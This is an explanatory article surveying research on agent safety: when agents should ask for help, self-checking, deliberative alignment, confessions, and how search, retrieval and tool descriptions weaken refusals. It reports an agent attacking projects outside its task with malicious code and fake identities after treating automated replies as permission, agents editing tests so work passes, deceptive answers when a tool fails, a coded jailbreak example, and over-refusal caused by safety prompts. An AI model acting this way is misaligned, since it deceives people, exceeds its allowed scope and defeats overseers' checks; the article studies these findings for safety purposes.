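Training can improve how well a model asks questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a new blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Its recall, precision and success rate all improved on 30 held-out tasks in each domain. Training only on SQL also improved the model's questions in software engineering, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned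 something more general than a list of typical SQL problems.

The reward strongly favours asking. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 plus 0.25 to the reward, so a question raises the reward on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. A team with little time to answer might want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

Newer models do much better, and the best score about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had the top score, 79.7, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. These scores may not be comparable with the original paper's results, because the leaderboard doesn't label its scores and Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of all tasks in the paper.

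### When to ask if people are busy

A question takes up someone's time, so an agent shouldn't ask whenever it has the slightest doubt. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a simple rule for an agent that can hand a problem to a stronger AI model, and the same reasoning applies to a person. Suppose the agent is right with probability p and the helper with probability q. Asking costs c, and a wrong answer causes harm D. When the agent has an answer ready, it should ask if

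p < q − c/D

The rule for saying "I don't know" can be extended to a helper who may also be wrong. The expected loss from asking is then c + (1 − q)D instead of c, where c is the loss from asking a question, q is the chance that the helper is right, and D is the loss from a mistake. If the helper is right 95% of the time and a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever p, its own chance of being right, is below 0.90. If a mistake is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to 0.45.

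The agent has to estimate p, and a confident mistake can lead to a large loss. Suppose it estimates p at 0.95 when the true value is 0.6, with c = 1 and D = 20. It answers by itself, with an expected loss of 8, when the loss from asking would have been 2. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from such decisions is limited by how far the agent's estimates are from the true probabilities, and argues that improving the estimates matters more than refining the rule.

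The urgency of a question depends on the possible harm as well as the agent's confidence. If the helper is right 99% of the time, asking prevents an expected harm of (0.99 − p)D, where p is the agent's chance of being right and D is the harm from a wrong decision. That is 3.9 for an agent that is 60% sure when D = 10, and 40 for an agent that is 95% sure when D = 1,000. If the person has time for only one of these questions, they should usually answer the more confident agent.

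Several agents may rely on the same person for answers, and an agent may be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In one example, a search has a 30% chance of success at first, 21% after one failure and 14% after two. If the agent has no other work to do, it should ask at once when interrupting the person does little harm. If an interruption is three times as bad as one period of delay, the agent should search once before asking, and if it is eight times as bad, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

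An agent with other work to do may have a reason to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In another example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it needs the person half the time. With one extra piece of work, it should ask immediately, and the chance that the person has to answer rises to 75%. An operator who judged agents by how rarely they asked would penalise the agent for asking immediately, even though that is the better policy here.

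Wang and colleagues also prove that no priority score based on each task alone always picks the right question to answer first. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If there is also a third task that only she can resolve, she should answer B's question first and let A's agent search the records, since the search will probably succeed and leave her free for the third task.

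The proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its combined penalty for delay, searches and interruptions was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The penalty leaves out harm, and the model assumes that every answer is correct. To use the policy for safety, an operator would have to include the harm from mistakes and allow for the person making more mistakes when she is overloaded.

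### Does the agent wait for the answer?

A clear rule about when to ask can prevent a lot of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tested models on simulated workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran them with and without a policy that listed when an agent must get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase. The table shows how often the agents caused particular kinds of harm.

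| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and a small one to GPT-6 Astra, which had less room to improve. It prevented more unauthorised transactions than data leaks, perhaps because a purchase is an obvious moment to ask, while an action that leaks data may not look risky. These figures don't show how many needless requests the policy caused.

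An agent can also ask for permission and then act without getting it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra hard simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the challenge, for example by submitting malicious code and creating fake identities to deceive the developers.

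Astra often tried to ask the user for permission to take some actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. The system card doesn't give the denominator of either percentage, so we can't use them to calculate how often Astra went ahead after asking. But the results show that asking for permission doesn't make an agent safer if it treats any reply as approval.

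Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Astra might be more careful with real targets. However, the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

Clearer instructions helped much more than leaving Astra to ask. Astra showed the out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

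## When does checking its own work make a model safer?

Checking its own work makes a model safer if the check rejects a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. A model that checks itself usually has only the information it had when it made the mistake, whereas asking a person adds that person's knowledge. The benefit of self-checking therefore depends on how easy the answer is to check and on whether the model makes the same mistakes when checking as when answering.

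### What a check does to the error rate

In *self-verification*, a system checks its own output before releasing it, or its own plan before carrying it out. After checking an answer, the system releases, revises or withholds it.

Suppose it withholds every answer that fails the check. Let e be the share of first answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers that the check catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. The error rate among released answers is then

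e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to a model that gets 20% of its first answers wrong.

| Check | s | f | Wrong answers released, per 100 | Answers withheld, per 100 | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Catches most mistakes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 24 | 5% |
| Shares many of the producer's mistakes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14 | 14 | 16% |
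| Rejects at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18 | 10 | 20% |

The error rate falls only if s is greater than f. Whether expected harm also falls depends on the harm D of a wrong answer and the harm c of a missing one. The check is protective if

esD > [es + (1 − e)f]c

With s at 0.8, checking makes the model safer only if a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a missing one. With s at 0.3, a wrong answer has to be more than about 2.3 times as harmful, because more than half of the withheld answers were correct.

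Revising carries a different risk that the model will replace a correct answer with a wrong one. It improves accuracy only if the model fixes wrong answers more often than it spoils correct ones.

### Early evidence against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

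Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in this way with GPT-4, its accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. The models could often produce a better answer but couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong.

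Extra attempts can also raise accuracy in a way that is mistaken for successful checking. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another, using nine responses per question, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, without debate, gave 88.2%.

Newer models do better on tasks where checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes one such task, a logic puzzle called SAT, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable to make a formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which a second look changed the result, for SAT and for multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

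| Model | SAT: wrong to right | SAT: right to wrong | BBEH: wrong to right | BBEH: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.75% |

On SAT, having models check their own answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku changed more than a third of its correct answers to wrong ones and did slightly worse overall. Checking tended to help more on the BBEH tasks whose answers two other models had rated as easier to verify.

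### Why models miss their own mistakes

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim was placed in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

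Across 14 models without reasoning training, models corrected errors 64.5% less often on average when the errors appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that models corrected planted errors more successfully, even without training in long reasoning.

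Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, though. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not have known enough to recognize most of their real errors.

A check that fails mainly on wrong answers is particularly dangerous. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers, and found that the odds of a mistaken judgement were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. If such a check rejected 10% of correct answers, it would catch only about 14% of wrong ones, and an error rate of 20% would fall to about 19% among the answers that passed. A user who trusted answers more because they had passed this check could end up worse off than with no check.

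### Do reasoning models check themselves better?

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and much of this writing is checking. The checks after the first complete answer seem to achieve little. In *First Try Matters* (2025), this later text used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, the units of text a model produces, but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers at this stage, all by fixing their formatting.

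Checks in the middle of the reasoning are more useful than checks of the finished answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted about 19 of them in each piece of reasoning, compared with 6 checks of the finished answer. When a model corrected a step midway, the new step was more likely to be right than the old one, and the model was more likely to use the new step than the old one to reach a correct answer.

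*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85% to 95% of self-checks merely confirm earlier work. That figure alone doesn't show that the checks are poor, since a perfect checker would also confirm 90% of steps if 90% were right. To judge the checker, we need to know how many of the wrong steps it caught.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured this more directly with 37 models on nine sets of problems. It defines a checker's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all first answers. In the earlier example, the gain is about 15 percentage points when s is 0.8 and 4 points when it is 0.3. Models gained least from checking their own answers. In the two model families that allowed a comparison before and after reasoning training, the training made models better at solving problems but more likely to accept their own wrong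 answers. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that reasoning training made two models worse at abstaining.

Part of the explanation may be that these models have already done most of their checking. Qwen3 models rechecked their work unprompted in 96% of outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining mistakes are ones the model has already failed to notice, so a small gain from an added check doesn't show that the ability to check is useless. To measure how much that ability helps a reasoning model, researchers would have to suppress the built-in checks and count the extra mistakes.

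Training a model to check its own work can help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after such training. They also got better at correcting errors as they reasoned.

### Using a different model as the checker

A checker is less likely to share the mistakes in an answer if a different model wrote it. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from another model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Checking also helped more in maths and logic than in factual recall. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it, unless the model can consult an outside source.

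Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus.

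Different models still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was larger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten model judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. By the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would carry less information than five independent ones.

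There may be errors that no checker can detect, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) includes this possibility in its model of cross-checking. Suppose no available checker can detect 20% of the errors, and each checker independently catches 80% of the rest. One checker misses 36% of all errors, two together miss about 23%, and ten together still miss about 20%, so the operator needs a different kind of check to get below 20%.

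### Tests and formal proofs

Running a program against a test provides information that rereading it does not, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model finds its own code convincing. The test still has to be right for the result to be reliable. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's own tests can reveal unusual cases, but that a test that expects the wrong behaviour can misdirect the repair.

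An experiment in *ExecCritic* (2026) shows both effects. One agent wrote tests for real software problems, and another used the results to repair the code but could not change the tests. The repair agent stayed the same while the source of the tests varied:

| Source of the tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No added tests | 61.2% |
| The untrained test-writing agent | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 65.3% |

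The added check made the system worse when the tests were poor and better when they were good. With further training for both the test writer and the repair agent, the system solved 72.6% of the problems without help from a stronger model. Because the repair agent also improved, that figure doesn't measure the value of better tests alone.

A formal proof is a stricter check because a proof-checking program accepts it only if each step follows from fixed rules. The program should therefore catch practically every error in the argument, but it can't check whether the proved statement is the one the user needed. A model that misunderstands what a payment system should do could prove the wrong property, just as it could test for the wrong behaviour.

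### Reasoning about safety rules before answering

A model can also check a request before answering it, by considering whether a reply would break its safety rules. OpenAI trained its o1 models to do this with a method called *deliberative alignment*. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that the developers started with a reasoning model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They put the relevant rules in its instructions, collected answers whose reasoning referred to those rules, and then deleted the rules. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model that could see the rules helped score the answers.

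In a published example, a user writes in a simple code to ask for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic site so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the request, recognises that the code is meant to get around its rules, and refuses. Its ability to reason and its knowledge of the rules both help it refuse.

OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) compares the model with the older GPT-4o. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. It also answered 94% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o, so it wasn't simply refusing more. But the models differ in many ways besides whether they reason about the rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

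Teaching a model the rules also doesn't give it the goal of following them. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the method helps a well-aligned model avoid mistakes when working within a written set of rules, but helps a badly aligned one "to do the wrong thing".

### Does the visible reasoning make the decision?

If reasoning about safety works as it appears to, a model should sometimes lean towards a harmful answer at first and then switch to a safe one. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) looked for this switch in four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B), using 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse.

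They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. For some of the training, they added more harmless requests. The probe predicted whether the model would finally refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Given a random refusal and a random compliance, it ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. A probe that used only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

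Being able to predict the decision doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, since many requests are easy to judge. So Ri and colleagues also cut off each model's reasoning partway and generated several answers from that point. With the first 20% of the reasoning fixed, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Only 15% to 34% of the reasoning texts contained a change of mind, and 71% to 92% of these changes made no statistically significant difference to the final decision.

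The closest thing to an ablation was a comparison of 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without it. In each model, the majority decision stayed the same for at least 70% of requests. Where it changed, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request.

Prompting a model to think about safety can also make it refuse more harmless requests. When the researchers began Olmo's reasoning with a short reminder to consider safety first, its rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its rate of refusing harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. If one in ten such requests were harmful, the reminder would prevent about 4 harmful answers per 100 requests and cause about 25 needless refusals. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer did more than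 about six times as much harm as a needless refusal. The reminder would probably cause fewer needless refusals on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose harmless test requests that tend to provoke refusals.

These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. Training a model to reason about rules might change its first reaction to a request, which would make it safer even if the reasoning it writes afterwards rarely changes the outcome. The open models are also fairly small, and the tests cover only whether to answer a single request. Reasoning could matter more for an agent partway through a long task, because it may learn something that changes which action is safe.

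### Owning up afterwards

A model can also check its work after finishing a task. In December 2025 OpenAI described "confessions", a method that trains a model to then disclose its own violations. Such disclosures could have helped in Gomez's experiment, where agents that edited a test and submitted a correct program rarely mentioned the edit.

But a confession comes after the violation, so it reduces harm only if someone reads it and can still undo some of the harm. Suppose a violation causes harm D, the model discloses it with probability d, and the operator can then undo a share r of the harm. The expected harm falls from D to D(1 − dr). If the model alters a test that the operator can fully restore, and it discloses 90% of such violations, the expected harm falls by 90%. If the model emails a customer list to a stranger, r is close to 0, so almost all the harm remains even if the model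 is certain to disclose it.

A model can disclose a violation and still go ahead with it, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did when it altered a faulty test on ImpossibleBench. A model also can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, so disclosure misses many of the same mistakes as self-verification. To prevent irreversible harm, an operator needs a check that runs before the action and can block it.

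## Do search and other fact-checking tools reduce errors?

Search usually reduces a model's factual errors, because it supplies information that the model can't get by rereading its own answer. But access to documents can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes even when the documents are harmless.

### How a search corrects an answer

A model that looks up a fact writes a query, reads some of the results and compares them with the answer it was going to give. It then keeps the answer, corrects it or declines to answer.

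Suppose a user asks whether SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing models, covers facts that change over time. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, give the false claim that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge" as an example of a hallucination. In fact, SimpleQA's creators required answers that don't change. A model that was about to make this claim could correct it by searching, but it might fail at any of four steps:

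1. Its query is too vague, and it finds a different set of questions.
2. It finds the right paper but reads only a short extract that doesn't mention the requirement.
3. It reads the requirement but doesn't notice that it contradicts the draft answer.
4. It notices the contradiction but gives the draft answer anyway, now with a real paper as its source.

If the model got each step right 90% of the time, it would correct only about 66% of such mistakes.

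The search tool may also stop working. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests in which the browsing tool was disabled or returned errors. o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of these tests, and GPT-5's reasoning version did so in 11%. Earlier models had made up information when the tool was unreliable, so an operator should test what a model does when a search fails.

### The same models with and without search

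OpenAI also tested both models with browsing on and off. The LongFact questions require detailed answers about concepts or about specific people, places and things, and the FActScore questions require biographies. The table shows the percentage of claims that were false.

| Questions | GPT-5 (reasoning), no browsing | GPT-5 (reasoning), browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
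| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, people, places and things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies and 24% to 43% of the errors on LongFact. But o3 with browsing still made more errors than GPT-5 without it on all three test sets, so the choice of model mattered more than browsing. OpenAI found that even the older GPT-4o, without browsing, got only 0.9% and 1.1% of its claims wrong on the two LongFact sets.

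o3 did the grading too, using its own browsing tool to check the claims. If an incorrect web page misled both the model and the grader, the error would not appear in these figures.

OpenAI ran other tests with browsing either on or off, but not both. In typical ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. On SimpleQA with browsing off, GPT-5 gave false answers to 40% of the questions.

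In February 2026, Fan and colleagues published a newer comparison that used harder questions. Models had to cite sources for their claims and answer two follow-up questions from another model. In law, research and medicine, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. In coding, a response counted as one if, for example, it used a nonexistent package or function. The table shows the hallucination rates.

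| Subject | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), no search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on coding, though these increases could be due to chance. The rates without search are so high partly because the model has to cite sources from memory, and a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Search would probably help less if the user didn't need citations.

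Search was better at preventing invented sources than at making claims match real ones. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share not supported by the cited source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, the unsupported share fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs, the format of many research papers. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus more encyclopaedia pages, which may explain much of the difference.

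OpenAI's two reports on GPT-5.6 don't repeat the comparison of the same model with and without search. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which users had flagged an error. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports about 60% fewer factual errors than an earlier model made. The hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience are for models without tools.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests models both from memory and with search, but uses different questions for each. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. The difference in questions may explain part of each gap.

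### Checking an answer claim by claim

Search can also help check an answer that a model has written. A program splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one and checks whether the evidence supports the claim.

An early program of this kind, SAFE, runs five searches per claim but reads only the extracts shown in the search results. It can reject a true claim, or accept a false one, when the relevant passage is elsewhere on the page. The checker that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard opens the sources, including PDFs. It searches up to five times, stops when it has enough evidence, and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

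Fan and colleagues compared three checkers with two postgraduate students on just over 120 claims. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. A new checker agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9% of claims, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. The gap between the first two is only about four claims and could be chance, but the new checker cost about a third as much to run. On whether a source existed, all three checkers agreed with the students at least 94% of the time.

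Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of a grader's accuracy. OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT conversations agreed with human reviewers on only 75% of claims, but researchers who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did.

Such a checker is less useful when few claims are false. Suppose it misjudges 12% of true claims and 12% of false ones. If 30 of 100 claims are false, it flags about 26 false claims and 8 true ones. If only 5 are false, it flags about 4 false claims and 11 true ones, so most of its warnings are mistaken. A model that already makes few errors needs a more accurate checker, or a person to review the flagged claims.

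A checker also depends on its sources. If a popular website repeats a myth, the checker may approve the myth. If a model wrote its answer from that website, the checker may find the same page and approve the answer. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the checker to trusted sources, such as official medical guidelines, but the checker will then find no evidence for some true claims.

### Can harmless documents weaken refusals?

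An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight gave unsafe answers clearly more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

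Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. An and colleagues classified 94.7% of the retrieved document sets as safe, and Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a large increase isn't inevitable.

Some models used harmless information in harmful ways. One turned a text about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Others added dangerous details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

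The experiment has two weaknesses. A document counted as unsafe only if two AI judges both flagged it, so some of the "safe" ones may have contained harmful information. The instructions also differed between the two settings, so the documents may not have caused the whole change.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more carefully. It gave five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a set of Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with related articles that lacked it, or with random harmless articles. It also gave them 1,000 harmless questions from another benchmark. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

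| Model | Harmless: no documents | Harmless: answer included | Harmful: no documents | Harmful: answer included | Harmful: related articles | Harmful: random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
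| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

When given documents that contained the answer, every model was far more accurate on harmless questions and far more likely to answer harmful ones. Not every correct answer to a harmful question is dangerous, but models also gave the most unsafe answers in this condition, according to separate safety ratings. The information came from ordinary Wikipedia articles, so this risk is separate from the danger of malicious instructions in retrieved text.

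The evidence that harmless documents weaken refusals is more mixed. Only Qwen gave clearly more unsafe answers with related articles that lacked the answer than with no documents. In one case, it refused a question about chemical weapons when it had no documents, but when given related articles, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied one from memory. Random articles led to the fewest unsafe answers, so a longer prompt doesn't by itself make a model less safe. However, some of the refusals with random articles occurred because the articles lacked the information, not because the question was harmful.

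### Search agents and their tool descriptions

An agent that runs its own searches can become more accurate but also less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. With web search, Llama 3.2's average score on factual questions rose from 3.30 to 3.68 out of 5, and its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 82% to 62%.

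Yu and colleagues conclude that safety prompts don't solve the problem, but their results vary by model. On the same requests, instructions to consider safety before searching and answering raised Llama's refusal rate back to 79%. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 75% to 57% with web search and recovered to 73% with the instructions. Mistral's fell from 86% to 57% with web search and was 55% with the instructions.

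Retrieved text may not be the only reason agents refuse fewer harmful requests, because connecting a search tool also adds a description of the tool to the prompt. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent with tools. A refusal signal inside the model also became worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones when tool descriptions were included in the usual structured format. It ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 74.0% of the time, down from 92.7% in the chatbot setting.

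Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text raised the figure to 88.5%, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 77.6%. The format seems to matter more than what the tools do, perhaps because models learned in training to treat it as a cue to act. If so, just connecting a search tool could weaken an agent's refusals before it has read anything.

The newest commercial models tested in the three retrieval studies were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have violated the terms of service. The size of the effect in today's leading models is therefore unknown.

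### When is search worth the risk?

Suppose a share m of requests is harmful. Search lowers the chance of a false answer to an ordinary question by a, and raises the chance of an unsafe answer to a harmful request by b. If a false answer causes harm D and an unsafe one causes harm H, search lowers expected harm when

(1 − m) × a × D > m × b × H

In the experiment by An and colleagues, search raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered unsafely by 8.9 percentage points. If 1% of requests are harmful and search prevents 10 false answers per 100 ordinary questions, then over 10,000 requests it prevents 990 false answers and adds 8.9 unsafe ones on average. Search therefore lowers expected harm if an unsafe answer is less than about 111 times as harmful as a false one. That is probably true for a homework helper, but it might not be for a system that people could ask about making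 weapons.

An operator can also try to make an agent comply with fewer harmful requests without giving up search. Pan and colleagues built a check that judges each request using plain-text tool descriptions before the agent can use its tools. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% while preserving the agents' ability to do their tasks. A similar check that used structured tool descriptions did worse, so the improvement didn't come only from adding a check.

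## Do tools for observing and undoing actions make an agent safer?

Tools for observing and undoing actions can make an agent safer. Observing a system helps the agent avoid mistakes, and undoing an action limits the damage from the mistakes it still makes. But checking a system's state helps only if the agent can see the part that matters and act on what it sees. Readable reasoning lets people and other models observe the agent, but it reveals less in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in the model before it. Undo tools can restore a file or a database, but they can't recall a message that someone has read.

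### Looking before acting

An agent that can write to a system but not read it has to act on what it remembers or assumes, which may be wrong or out of date, so it may delete the wrong file. It may also fail to notice that it needs to ask a question, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on HiL-Bench when it didn't have its inspection tools.

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage one false record can do. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 150 coding tasks along with stored notes about each project. When all the notes were correct, the model handled 80.7% of the tasks correctly and took no unsafe actions. When the researchers made one note in each task false and changed nothing else, it handled 38.7% correctly and took an unsafe action in 42.7%. This can happen in practice without an attacker, because notes go out of date as a project changes.

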